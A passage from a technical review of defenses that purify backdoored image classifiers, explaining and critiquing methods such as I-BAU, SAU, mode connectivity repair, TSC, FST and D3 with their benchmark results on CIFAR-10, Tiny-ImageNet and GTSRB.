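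Zhu and colleagues raise this objection in their 2026 paper on complete unlearning. They argue that PAM inherits the weaknesses of BTI-DBF, which has trouble when a trigger relies on features that the network also needs for clean images. They tested PAM independently on three datasets, though they had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing it with their own defense. The third dataset is GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Their attacks included three that Min and colleagues had used, one of which, SSBA, they call ISSBA. The table gives PAM's ASR after retuning for those three, and the means over all nine or ten attacks for PAM and BTI-DBF.

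| Dataset and network | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA | PAM, all attacks | BTI-DBF, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.10 | 20.00 | 1.90 | 45.18 | 68.33 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.34 | 76.00 | 0.70 | 64.61 | 75.95 |
| GTSRB, VGG19 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 31.89 | 35.54 |

PAM still does better than BTI-DBF on average, but by 4 to 23 points instead of almost 88. Much of the shortfall comes from attacks that Min and colleagues never tried. But the *BadNets* result on CIFAR-10 contradicts theirs, which was an ASR of 1.47% at the same 10% poisoning rate and with the same number of poisoned retuning images.

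Some results suggest that PAM did not run as intended in this test. Its mean clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.14%, seven points below that of the backdoored models, whereas Min and colleagues lost about two points. For *Blended* on Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 50.08% to 25.05% and the ASR was still 34.20% before retuning, so the purification had failed. Zhu and colleagues give no value for ρ in their description of the defense settings, but a poorly chosen ρ probably doesn't explain the results by itself. Min and colleagues' ablation suggests that too small a value would have preserved accuracy and too large a value would have preserved resistance, yet PAM lost a good deal of both on CIFAR-10. Poorer reconstructions or a different training schedule seem more likely causes.

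Zhu and colleagues also used Min and colleagues' method to attack PAM's models by altering the inputs, without retraining the models. A small network learns to change images so that the purified model responds as its retuned version would. The mean ASR on CIFAR-10 was 30.72% for PAM and 56.19% for BTI-DBF. With *BadNets*, PAM's ASR was 11.00%, compared with 58.10% after retuning.

The retuning test may have been harsher than the original, since Zhu and colleagues seem to have mixed the poisoned images with far fewer clean ones. But exact purification scored 0.00% on both *BadNets* and *Blended* in the same CIFAR-10 test, so a model can pass it. On Tiny-ImageNet, even exact purification reached 42.30% with *Blended*, so PAM's 76.00% there is less informative than its failure against *BadNets* on CIFAR-10.

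## Shared adversarial unlearning

PAM depends on a good reconstruction of the trigger. Adversarial unlearning doesn't need one, because it trains the model against the most misleading image changes that a search can find. A model that resists every change up to a certain size also resists any trigger within that size.

### One perturbation for all images

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, used this idea to build I-BAU. Its objective is

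min over W of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, W) ],

where H is the average loss on the defender's clean images after adding the perturbation δ to each of them, measured against their correct labels, and C limits the size of δ.

Ordinary adversarial training, which protects classifiers against small image changes, computes a separate perturbation for each image. I-BAU uses the same δ for all of them, because a fixed patch or overlay also has to work on every image. The search raises the loss on the correct label because the defender doesn't know the attacker's label. This also lets I-BAU handle attacks with many target labels. It reduced the ASR from 85.0% to 10.5% against a *BadNets* variant that moves every class to the next one, but also lowered clean accuracy by six points. Three defenses that reconstruct triggers either left the ASR above 56% or found no trigger.

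Simply alternating between search and training gave erratic results over 20 runs. The reason lies in the gradient of the worst-case loss, which has two parts:

∂H/∂W + (dδ/dW)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ.

The second part accounts for how the worst perturbation changes with the weights. At an exact maximum inside the size limit, ∂H/∂δ is zero and the second part disappears, so alternation would be enough. A real search stops before the maximum, so I-BAU approximates the second part from second derivatives of H. Its ASR then fell quickly and smoothly.

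On CIFAR-10, with a small VGG network (an older convolutional design) and 20% poisoning, I-BAU used 5,000 clean images to reduce the ASR of seven single-target attacks from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still reduced one attack's ASR to 4.0%, but clean accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 76.9%.

Small changes can mislead any image classifier, including one that was never poisoned. I-BAU's objective does not distinguish these ordinary weaknesses from the backdoor, so training may end up correcting errors unrelated to the trigger. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make this objection to adversarial training in general in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*. They also point out that a single δ is a poor match for triggers that vary from image to image. In their CIFAR-10 tests, I-BAU left an ASR of 63.4% for the Input-aware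 attack, which has such a trigger.

### Errors that both models make

Wei and colleagues' defense, SAU, uses the backdoored model to decide which errors matter. If the trigger still works on the purified model, both models give a triggered image the attacker's label, so a perturbation that leads them to different labels can't be a working trigger.

A *shared adversarial example* is a perturbed image to which both models give the same wrong label. Let h₀ and h be the labels given by the backdoored model W0 and the current model W, and let y be the correct label. The condition for an image x and perturbation ε is

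h₀(x + ε) = h(x + ε) ≠ y.

Take a classifier with three classes, frog, airplane and truck, and an attacker who wants every triggered image labeled "airplane". Three perturbations of one frog image all mislead the current model:

| Perturbation | Label from W0 | Label from W | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | airplane | airplane | yes |
| Noise A | frog | truck | no |
| Noise B | airplane | truck | no |

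Adversarial training would try to correct all three errors, but SAU needs to correct only the first, because noise A exploits a weakness that W0 doesn't have and noise B no longer produces W0's label in the current model.

### The bound on the backdoor risk

The backdoor risk R_bd is the ASR on the defender's clean images with the trigger added. The adversarial risk R_adv is the share of images outside the attacker's target class for which some allowed perturbation makes W give a wrong label. Wei and colleagues assume that the change the trigger makes to each image is an allowed perturbation. R_adv then already covers the trigger, so R_bd ≤ R_adv.

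To tighten this bound, they divide W's errors into three groups:

- shared errors on images for which the trigger works in W0
- other errors on those same images
- errors on images for which the trigger fails in W0

When the trigger works in both models, the result is a shared error, so the middle group can't contain a successful attack. Dropping it gives the *sub-adversarial risk* R_sub, the share of images for which some perturbation causes an error in either remaining group. It follows that

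R_bd ≤ R_sub ≤ R_adv.

In the frog example, suppose training corrects only the error caused by the trigger. The image still counts towards R_adv because noise A and noise B still mislead the model. It no longer counts towards R_sub if no other perturbation causes a shared error.

The defender can't compute R_sub without knowing the target class and the images on which the trigger works. SAU instead minimizes R_share, the share of all clean images that have a shared adversarial example. This replacement isn't strictly an upper bound, but Wei and colleagues' analysis of the gap implies one. With ten equally large classes, it is

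R_bd ≤ R_share / 0.9 + (1 − ASR of W0).

If W0 has an ASR of 98% and R_share is 2%, the purified model's ASR is at most 4.2%. R_share refers to the worst allowed perturbation, but SAU's search takes only five steps per image and can miss shared adversarial examples, so a low measured value doesn't guarantee a low ASR.

### The two levels of training

Training starts with W = W0 and alternates between finding perturbations and updating the weights. For each clean image, the search looks for the allowed ε that maximizes

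λ₃ · ½ [CE(W) + CE(W0)] − λ₄ · JS(W, W0).

CE is each model's cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, on the perturbed image. Raising it pushes both models' predictions away from the correct label. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' output probabilities, and it is zero when those are identical. The cross-entropy terms are necessary because the divergence can be zero when both models predict the correct label.

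At the first update the two models are identical, so JS is zero for every perturbation and every adversarial example is shared. At this point SAU is just attacking the backdoored model, and it becomes more selective as W changes.

The weight update minimizes

λ₁ · CE(clean image) + λ₂ · [−log(1 − p)],

where p is the probability that W assigns to W0's label for the perturbed image. The second term applies only if W0's label is wrong. Wei and colleagues set λ₃ to 0.01 and the other weights to 1.

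Suppose W gives the triggered frog a probability of 0.6 for airplane, 0.3 for frog and 0.1 for truck. The second term is then −log 0.4, or 0.92. The table shows two ways training could lower it.

| Airplane / frog / truck | SAU's term | Cross-entropy with the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

SAU's term has the same value whether the model classifies the frog correctly or as a truck. Its gradient raises the scores of the other labels in proportion to their current probabilities, so from the starting point it raises the frog score three times as much as the truck score. If truck had been the runner-up, the truck score would have received most of the increase.

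### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Wei and colleagues tested SAU on PreAct-ResNet18 with 10% of the training images poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the defender had 2,500 clean images. The paper reports ASR, clean accuracy and *robust accuracy* (R-ACC), the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly. Both R-ACC and ASR exclude images from the target class.

Three of their attacks have not appeared earlier in this report. LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern, SIG adds a wave pattern to images of the target class without changing their labels, and WaNet slightly warps the image. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent, before and after purification.

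| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | R-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 → 89.31 | 95.03 → 1.53 | 4.67 → 88.81 |
| Blended | 93.47 → 90.96 | 99.92 → 6.14 | 0.08 → 64.89 |
| Input-aware | 90.67 → 91.59 | 98.26 → 1.27 | 1.66 → 88.54 |
| LF | 93.19 → 90.32 | 99.28 → 4.18 | 0.71 → 81.54 |
| SIG | 84.48 → 88.56 | 98.27 → 1.67 | 1.72 → 57.96 |
| SSBA | 92.88 → 90.84 | 97.86 → 1.79 | 1.99 → 85.83 |
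| WaNet | 91.25 → 91.26 | 89.73 → 1.02 | 9.76 → 90.28 |
| Mean | 91.04 → 90.41 | 96.91 → 2.51 | 2.94 → 79.69 |

The mean loss of clean accuracy, 0.6 points, understates the usual loss because the SIG attack had lowered the backdoored model's accuracy and purification recovered some of it. Excluding SIG, the mean loss is 1.4 points. Clean accuracy also depends on how many clean images SAU has. With 500, it stayed between 83% and 89% on the three attacks tested, but with 50 it fell to between 67% and 74%.

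On Tiny-ImageNet, SAU reduced the ASR to below 1% for BadNets, Blended, Input-aware and LF, while clean accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points from about 56%. SAU failed against WaNet, and Wei and colleagues attribute this to the size of the trigger. The largest change WaNet makes to any pixel averages 0.348 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.172 on CIFAR-10, while SAU's search allows changes of at most 0.2.

Size can't be the whole explanation. When Wei and colleagues halved the limit to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the average WaNet trigger was well outside it, yet SAU still reduced that attack's ASR to 3.12%. The *BadNets* trigger is a white patch, which changes dark pixels by almost 1 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and SAU handles it easily on both datasets. So SAU often works even when the assumption behind its bound fails. Perhaps weaker versions of a trigger also activate the backdoor, and the search finds those.

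Wei and colleagues also replaced each half of SAU with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. The next table gives clean accuracy / ASR on Tiny-ImageNet after 20 epochs.

| Perturbations | Training loss | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU's | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.47 / 0.02 | 51.31 / 0.72 |
| Shared | Correct label | 37.21 / 0.30 | 38.35 / 1.77 | 36.68 / 0.17 |
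| Ordinary | SAU's | 53.05 / 28.57 | 53.16 / 69.22 | 52.57 / 68.65 |
| Ordinary | Correct label | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.39 / 38.03 | 46.69 / 13.68 |

Shared perturbations bring the ASR close to zero with either loss, which is good evidence for the idea behind SAU. Training on the correct labels of shared examples lowers clean accuracy by 13 to 15 points more than SAU's loss does. Ordinary perturbations work badly with SAU's loss, probably because many of them don't mislead W0 and so add nothing to the loss.

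### When the trigger still causes errors

A low ASR means that triggered images rarely get the attacker's label, but they may still get another wrong label. The share that do is 100% minus the sum of the ASR and the R-ACC, and it is very large in some of Wei and colleagues' tests.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | ASR | R-ACC | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18, BadNets | 89.31 | 1.53 | 88.81 | 9.66 |
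| CIFAR-10, VGG19, BadNets | 86.71 | 0.08 | 32.77 | 67.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19, SIG | 84.87 | 0.11 | 10.82 | 89.07 |
| GTSRB, VGG19, Input-aware | 96.48 | 0.01 | 11.34 | 88.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18, Blended | 50.30 | 0.06 | 25.27 | 74.67 |

The VGG19 purified of *BadNets* has a lower ASR than the PreAct-ResNet18, but the patch makes it misclassify most images that it would otherwise get right. An attacker can no longer make the network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign of their choice, but may still be able to stop it from recognizing the stop sign. Such a model also does not meet the definition of complete unlearning.

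A low R-ACC can be partly due to the trigger obscuring the image, especially with overlays such as *Blended* and SIG. A clean model's accuracy on the same triggered images would show how large this effect is. It is a weak explanation for a small patch, and Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion defense, reached an R-ACC of 88.01% with an ASR of 1.00% in the same VGG19 test.

A likely reason is that SAU's loss penalizes W0's label without favoring the correct one. The network could keep its trigger detector and connect it to a different output. Training shared examples with their correct labels might prevent this, but Wei and colleagues' comparison of the two losses doesn't include R-ACC.

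### Distance in behavior and distance in weights

SAU appeared before Min and colleagues' analysis of the path, and its objective doesn't include the distance between weights. It moves the purified model away from W0 in behavior, by making their predictions differ on images that W0 misclassifies, whereas PAM works on the weights directly.

Disagreement does imply some distance, since identical weights give identical outputs. If a model's output on an image changes by at most K for each unit of movement in the weights, then

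‖W − W0‖ ≥ (change in output) / K.

With K = 100, a 0.9 drop in probability guarantees a distance of only 0.009. Deep networks can be very sensitive to their weights, so the guarantee is nearly worthless.

A long distance wouldn't prove much either. SAU uses the Adam optimizer, whose first update moves almost every weight by the learning rate, here 0.0001. In a network with 11 million weights, that single update covers a distance of about 0.33, close to PAM's shortest probe of 0.4, yet it may barely have affected the backdoor.

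In the toy model, where the trigger works when b exceeds 0.5, the purified models (1, 0.4) and (1, −2) both classify every triggered image differently from W0. The first is much easier to convert back, but we can't tell this from their outputs on triggered images alone.

SAU's search could still create some margin if it finds perturbations that activate the trigger detector more strongly than the trigger does. Suppose one is twice as strong, so it misleads the model when 2b exceeds 0.5. Training against it lowers b to 0.25, and an attacker must then raise b by 0.25 instead of 0.1. Even an arbitrarily strong perturbation would only lower b to 0, for a margin of 0.5. PAM's margin in the same model equals ρ, which is not limited to 0.5.

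Min and colleagues didn't include SAU, so their curves don't show where its backdoor returns on the line to W0. But in the 2026 retuning test by Zhu, Wei and colleagues, SAU's *BadNets* model relearned the backdoor almost completely, as I-BAU's models did in Min and colleagues' test. Training it to disagree with the backdoored model evidently didn't prevent this. If Min and colleagues' explanation is right, the trigger should return early on the line from SAU's model to W0, which a path curve could test. If the trigger instead stayed inactive for most of the line, position on the line couldn't be what determines resistance, since the model relearned so easily.

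## Defenses that use curves, permutations or distance

PAM and SAU train on altered images, either adversarial examples or images with reconstructed triggers. Other defenses leave the images unaltered and work on the weights, by mixing the backdoored model with another network or by rewarding distance from W0. These defenses need only clean images, so they don't depend on reconstructing the trigger, but nothing in their training data indicates which behavior to remove.

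### A curve between two networks

In 2018 Garipov and colleagues showed that a simple curve can usually avoid the barrier on the straight line between two independently trained networks. Most defenses of this kind use the quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)M + t²B, for t from 0 to 1.

A and B are the weights of the two networks. M is a third set of weights, and the curve bends towards it. The coefficients always add up to 1, so each network on the curve is a weighted average of the three.

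| t | Coefficient of A | Coefficient of M | Coefficient of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Training leaves A and B fixed and adjusts only M, which starts halfway between them. Each step picks a random t, builds the network φ(t), computes its loss on a batch of images and changes M to lower that loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for M is 2t(1 − t) times the gradient for φ(t), so networks near the middle of the curve influence M the most. Over many steps, M moves to where the average loss along the curve is low.

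Writing M as (A + B)/2 + D gives an equivalent formula:

φ(t) = (1 − t)A + tB + 2t(1 − t)D.

The curve is therefore the straight line plus a bend D. Since M starts at the midpoint, D starts at zero and training begins on the straight line.

### Repairing two backdoored models

In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used these curves to repair backdoored classifiers, a defense now known as mode connectivity repair. They assumed a user has a few clean images and two suspect models with the same architecture. To simulate this, they trained two networks separately on the same poisoned data, in which 10% of the images had a white block in the bottom right corner. They then trained a curve between the networks for 100 epochs, using only clean images.

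The trigger worked almost every time at both ends of the curve but failed on most of the networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9. The failure at t = 0.1 is surprising because the first backdoored model still has a coefficient of 0.81 there. The networks in this range also mostly classified triggered images correctly. Except near the ends of the curve, their error on triggered images followed the same trend as their error on clean ones.

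A plausible reason is that two separately trained networks detect the trigger with different neurons. Averaging their weights disrupts both detectors, along with much of what the networks need for ordinary images. Training on clean images repairs the ordinary features, but the network can fit those images without repairing the detectors. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this when they compared how the loss responds to small changes in the input image. Networks on the curve differed more from the endpoints in this response on triggered images than on clean ones.

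The next table shows how the number of clean images affects the result. Each cell gives clean accuracy / ASR in percent. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Network and dataset | Method | 2,500 images | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Curve, t = 0.1 | 88 / 1.1 | 83 / 0.8 | 80 / 1.5 | 77 / 3.3 | 63 / 2.5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 84 / 1.5 | 82 / 0.9 | 78 / 0.5 | 74 / 1.9 | 46 / 2.8 |
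| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Curve, t = 0.2 | 87 / 0.6 | 83 / 1.2 | 80 / 1.3 | 77 / 2.3 | 67 / 5.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 85 / 0.7 | 84 / 8.7 | 83 / 19 | 83 / 20 | 72 / 18 |
| ResNet, SVHN | Curve, t = 0.2 | 96 / 2.5 | 94 / 3 | 93 / 3.6 | 89 / 4.3 | 82 / 16 |
| ResNet, SVHN | Fine-tuning | 96 / 14 | 94 / 7 | 91 / 29 | 89 / 63 | 76 / 60 |

Having fewer clean images mainly lowers clean accuracy. On VGG, plain fine-tuning suppressed the trigger as well as the curve did, so those results are weak evidence for using the curve to remove backdoors. The ResNet results are stronger evidence. With 250 images on SVHN, both methods kept 89% clean accuracy, but the ASR was 63% after fine-tuning and 4.3% with the curve.

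The value of t varies between networks, and Zhao and colleagues report results at t = 0.7 for a VGG on SVHN. A defender can measure clean accuracy along the curve but not the ASR, and so has to choose t without knowing where the trigger stops working. A value near the middle is probably safer, but clean accuracy tends to be lowest there.

Zhao and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the backdoored models, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two models' weights. For the VGG on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 21% with an ASR of 97% for one model, and to 24% with an ASR of 91% for the other. A network that gives nearly every image the attacker's label would produce similar numbers, so the high ASR may reflect a broken network rather than a surviving backdoor. The Weight Distortion method of Siddiqui and colleagues also adds noise but then fine-tunes the network,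 a step missing from this comparison.

An attacker who expects this defense can train both endpoints and a curve between them on poisoned data, so that the trigger works everywhere on that curve. The defender's curve has the same endpoints but a different M. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the networks on it resisted the trigger for t between about 0.25 and 0.75, a narrower range than before. With 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.27 had a clean accuracy of 90% and an ASR of 3.8%. Fine-tuning did nearly as well, at 88% and 4.1%.

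### Why a fine-tuned copy makes a poor endpoint

Few defenders have two separately trained backdoored models. For a defender with only one, Zhao and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a copy on clean images and using the copy as the second endpoint. But the copy isn't trained separately from the original, so the pair lacks the property that made the curve useful.

Training begins on the straight line between the endpoints. If the endpoints were trained independently, that line crosses a barrier on clean images, so the gradients are large and M has to move a long way. If one endpoint is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the two usually share a basin on clean images, so every network on the line already classifies those images well. The gradients are then small, and the curve hardly bends. If the trigger works at both endpoints and along the line, it will probably keep working along the curve.

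Peng and colleagues found this with the SSBA backdoor. In their CIFAR-10 tests, *Blended* still had an ASR of 99% at 5% poisoning after repair with a fine-tuned endpoint. Zhao and colleagues report some success with a single backdoored model, but in their example, fine-tuning on 2,000 images had already disabled the trigger in the second endpoint. When they trained the curve on 250 images, the trigger stopped working completely at t = 0.25, but clean accuracy was lower there than at t = 1, so the defender would have done better to keep the fine-tuned model.

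### Reordering the neurons

Peng and colleagues' defense, *Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity* (TSC), creates a more useful second endpoint from the same model. It relies on permutation symmetry, the freedom to reorder neurons within a layer.

An example network has two inputs and two hidden neurons. Input c measures how much the picture looks like an airplane, and input s is the strength of the trigger, which is zero on clean images. The network's score for "airplane" is ReLU(c) + 4·ReLU(s).

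| Network | First neuron | Second neuron | Airplane score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | input c, outgoing weight 1 | input s, outgoing weight 4 | ReLU(c) + 4·ReLU(s) |
| Reordered | input s, outgoing weight 4 | input c, outgoing weight 1 | ReLU(c) + 4·ReLU(s) |
| Halfway between them | input (c + s)/2, outgoing weight 2.5 | input (c + s)/2, outgoing weight 2.5 | 2.5·ReLU(c + s) |

In the halfway network, a clean airplane with c = 1 scores 2.5 instead of 1, and a trigger with s = 1 on an image with c = 0 scores 2.5 instead of 4. Training on clean images corrects the first error by lowering the weights that c passes through. It can't correct the second, because s is always zero in those images and the weights on s receive no gradient. A trigger that needs a score of 3 to override the rest of the picture therefore no longer works.

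If the second endpoint were a lightly fine-tuned copy with its neurons in the original order, the halfway network would still give the trigger a score of about 4.

In a deep network, reordering a layer's neurons means reordering the rows of its weight matrix and the matching columns of the next layer's. If the matrix P_l reorders layer l, the layer's weights W_l become

P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ,

and the network gives the same output for every input. A layer with 64 neurons has 64! possible orderings, or about 10⁸⁹.

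Researchers normally use this freedom to *align* two networks. They run both on the same images and reorder the neurons of one so that each is paired with the neuron in the other network that behaves most like it. This means minimizing

Σ ‖x_A − P x_B‖²,

where x_A and x_B are the activations of the two networks in one layer and the sum runs over the images. The Hungarian algorithm solves this matching problem exactly. Alignment can remove the barrier between two independently trained networks. TSC begins by doing the opposite. It compares the backdoored model with its own copy and maximizes the sum, which pairs each neuron with one that behaves differently.

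### The two stages of TSC

Reordering alone removes nothing, so TSC uses the reordered copy only as an endpoint. Each round has five steps:

1. Copy the current model and reorder the copy's neurons to be as badly matched with the original's as possible.
2. Train a Bézier curve between the two on clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4.
3. Reorder that network's neurons to match the current model's again.
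4. Train a second curve, from the current model to the realigned network, and take the network at t = 0.4.
5. Fine-tune the result slightly and use it as the current model in the next round.

The first curve raises the loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's label, but it also raises the loss on clean images. The second curve recovers clean accuracy by moving part of the way back towards the current model. In Peng and colleagues' plots, the loss on triggered images rises along this second curve, and the networks on it have a lower clean loss than the network taken from the first curve.

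One round isn't enough, and they recommend three. If M barely moved during training of the second curve, the network at t = 0.4 would be 60% the current model and 40% the realigned network, so each round could leave much of the current model in place. With two curves per round and 200 epochs per curve, three rounds take 1,200 epochs on the clean images, not counting the fine-tuning between rounds.

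The defender can train the curves with the original model's training objective, so TSC also works on image encoders trained without labels. For these encoders, Peng and colleagues recommend t = 0.25 and two rounds.

They varied t and the number of rounds for a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, averaging the results over twelve attacks. Moving t towards 0.5 or adding rounds removed more of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy. As t rose from 0.5 to 0.95, accuracy improved and removal weakened. The number of rounds mattered more at low poisoning rates. A few rounds were enough for BadNets, Input-aware and LC at 10% poisoning, but at 1%, stopping every attack took three rounds.

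With the default settings, TSC lowered the ASR of all the attacks on supervised classifiers to below 15%, which Peng and colleagues count as a successful defense. On two other architectures, the highest ASR among eight attacks was 9.1% (VGG19) and 6.9% (Inception-v3). Applying TSC to models that had never been poisoned lowered their clean accuracy from 93.1% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.3% to 81.4% on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

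Peng and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the backdoored model, its reordered copy and the curve between them on poisoned data. TSC still kept the ASR at or below 7.3% on CIFAR-10. They say this is because the defender trains its curve only on clean images, and because there are so many badly matched orderings that the defender may not arrive at the attacker's copy.

These results don't isolate the contribution of the reordering. Replacing the worst-matched ordering with a random one would show whether the choice of ordering matters. Fine-tuning for 1,200 epochs without any curves would be another useful control. TSC would also need the retuning test.

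### What the theorem establishes

Peng and colleagues support TSC with a theorem about curves from a network A to two other networks, B and C. For a given dataset, let F_l(A, B) be the distance between the activations of A and B in layer l. Their Theorem 4.2 assumes that all three networks perform well on the data and that:

- F_l(A, B) ≤ F_l(A, C) in every layer, so A's activations are at least as close to B's as to C's
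- the weights of B and C have the same overall size in every layer
- the bends of the two curves also have the same size in every layer
- the activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs.

Under these conditions, there are upper bounds U_AB and U_AC on the average losses along the two curves such that

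U_AB ≤ U_AC.

Corollary 4.3 applies this to different orderings of B's neurons. It gives

U_aligned ≤ U_unchanged ≤ U_misaligned.

Reordering doesn't change the size of the weights, so the condition on the endpoints holds automatically. The condition on the bends is still an assumption. It is doubtful because a curve that has to avoid a barrier probably needs a larger bend than one that stays inside a basin.

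The theorem compares upper bounds on the losses, so it doesn't establish which loss is lower. If the bounds are 2 for the aligned curve and 5 for the misaligned one, the actual losses could be 1.5 and 0.3, and misaligning the networks would have lowered the loss. Read literally, the statement that such bounds exist is almost trivial, because any number larger than an upper bound is also an upper bound, and one can therefore always pick a suitable U_AC.

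The useful content is in the specific bounds that the proof constructs. In the first layer, for one image x, the activations at position t differ from A's by at most

t·F₁(A, B) + 2t(1 − t)·‖bend in layer 1‖·‖x‖.

In the proof, a larger difference between the endpoints allows a larger change in the activations and, through the later layers, in the loss, but it doesn't guarantee either change.

The argument also treats clean and triggered images alike, since misaligning the neurons raises the bound on the loss for both and realigning them lowers it for both. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the harm to clean images and added the second stage for that reason. But TSC has to raise the loss on triggered images while keeping the loss on clean images low, and only training on clean images can separate the two. The theorem doesn't model this training, so the measured losses are much better evidence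 for TSC than the bounds are.

### Moving the final layer

TSC changes the whole network, while FST focuses on its final layer. In a ResNet-18, this layer is a matrix w that turns 512 features into a score for each class. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) developed FST in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* after comparing ways to fine-tune different parts of the network. The table shows their results averaged over four attacks on CIFAR-10, each at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%.

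| Layers that training changes | Final layer starts as | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | backdoored | 94.68 | 89.94 |
| Final layer only | backdoored | 94.35 | 90.91 |
| All layers | backdoored | 92.61 | 74.36 |
| All layers | random | 93.64 | 52.60 |
| All except the final layer | random | 91.81 | 15.11 |

The last method lowers the attack success rate most because the final layer is random and fixed, so the features have to adapt to it. However, it doesn't work against every attack. At a 1% poisoning rate, the LC attack still had a success rate of 65%.

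At poisoning rates of 10% or more, tuning only the final layer brought the ASR below 5% for all four attacks. Min and colleagues explain this with plots of the features under the *Blended* attack. At 10% poisoning, triggered images formed a separate group, which a new final layer could learn to classify differently, but at 1% they were mixed with images of the target class. The successes at high poisoning rates are clear cases of suppression, because the defense left the layers that compute the features unchanged, including whatever they did to detect the trigger.

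FST trains all layers but adds a penalty that pushes the final layer away from its backdoored weights w₀. It starts from a random w and solves

min over all weights of L_clean + α⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖.

The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies the corresponding entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. L_clean is the loss on clean images, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If its size were not constrained, w could grow without limit in the direction opposite to w₀.

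With the size fixed, the penalty is equivalent to rewarding distance, since

‖w − w₀‖² = 2‖w₀‖² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩.

A random w has an inner product with w₀ near zero, so it starts about 1.41‖w₀‖ away. The penalty can increase this distance to at most 2‖w₀‖, when w = −w₀. The features then have to change for the network to keep classifying clean images correctly. FST takes only ten epochs and suppresses triggers well, but its models relearned the backdoor almost completely in the retuning test, so moving one layer a long way evidently didn't prevent relearning.

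### Making distance the objective

*Distance-Driven Detoxification* (D3) generalizes this idea. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, began by asking why plain fine-tuning fails. (Wei and Zha also worked on SAU.) They fine-tuned backdoored PreAct-ResNet18 models on all available clean images, then examined the line

W0 + t(W_ft − W0), for t from 0 to 2,

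where W_ft are the fine-tuned weights. Between t = 0 and t = 1, clean loss fell, but the trigger kept working for three of the four attacks, with *BadNets* as the exception. Beyond t = 1, the ASR dropped considerably while clean loss barely changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too soon.

This is close to the earlier proposal to push a purified model further along its own line. But Wei and colleagues measured the ASR at each point, not how easily the model relearns the backdoor.

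They explain the result with a quadratic approximation. If W0 is a minimum of the backdoor loss, meaning the loss on triggered images against the attacker's label, then moving along d = W_ft − W0 raises that loss by about

(t²/2) · dᵀHd,

where H is the curvature at W0. Going twice as far should therefore raise the loss four times as much. This holds only near W0, and only if the loss curves upwards in the direction of d. At a minimum the curvature can't be negative, but it can be zero, as it is in the direction of a in the toy model.

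The basic version of D3 looks for the most distant model that still classifies clean images well:

max over W of d(W, W0), subject to L_clean(W) ≤ ε.

Here d is a measure of distance and ε is the highest acceptable clean loss. With few clean images, a distant model could fit those images and do badly on others, so Wei and colleagues reward distance in only one or a few layers, W_s. They also fix the size of those layers, because otherwise the model could gain distance by scaling its weights up or down. Finally, they replace the limit on clean loss with a penalty:

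min over W of −d(W_s, W0_s) + λ·max(0, L_clean(W) − ε), with ‖W_s‖ = ‖W0_s‖.

While the clean loss is below ε, training only increases the distance. Once the loss exceeds ε, the penalty, weighted by λ, pushes it back down. After each step, the defender rescales W_s to its original size.

By default, W_s is the final layer, d is the straight-line distance, λ is 10 and ε is 0.1. A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90% on the correct label. With these settings, D3 moves the same layer as FST, in the same direction. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* describes FST as a special case of D3, with ε = 0 and a negative inner product as the distance. Unlike D3, FST also starts from a random final layer.

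Fixing the norm of a layer's weights doesn't rule out every weight change that leaves predictions the same. Suppose a final layer has one feature and two classes, with weights 1 and −1. For a feature value x, the class scores differ by 2x. Changing the weights to √2 and 0 keeps their norm at √2, and if the earlier layers change to multiply the feature by √2, the scores still differ by 2x. The final layer's weights have moved a distance of 1.08, out of a maximum of 2.83 at that norm, but every prediction is the same, including those on triggered images.

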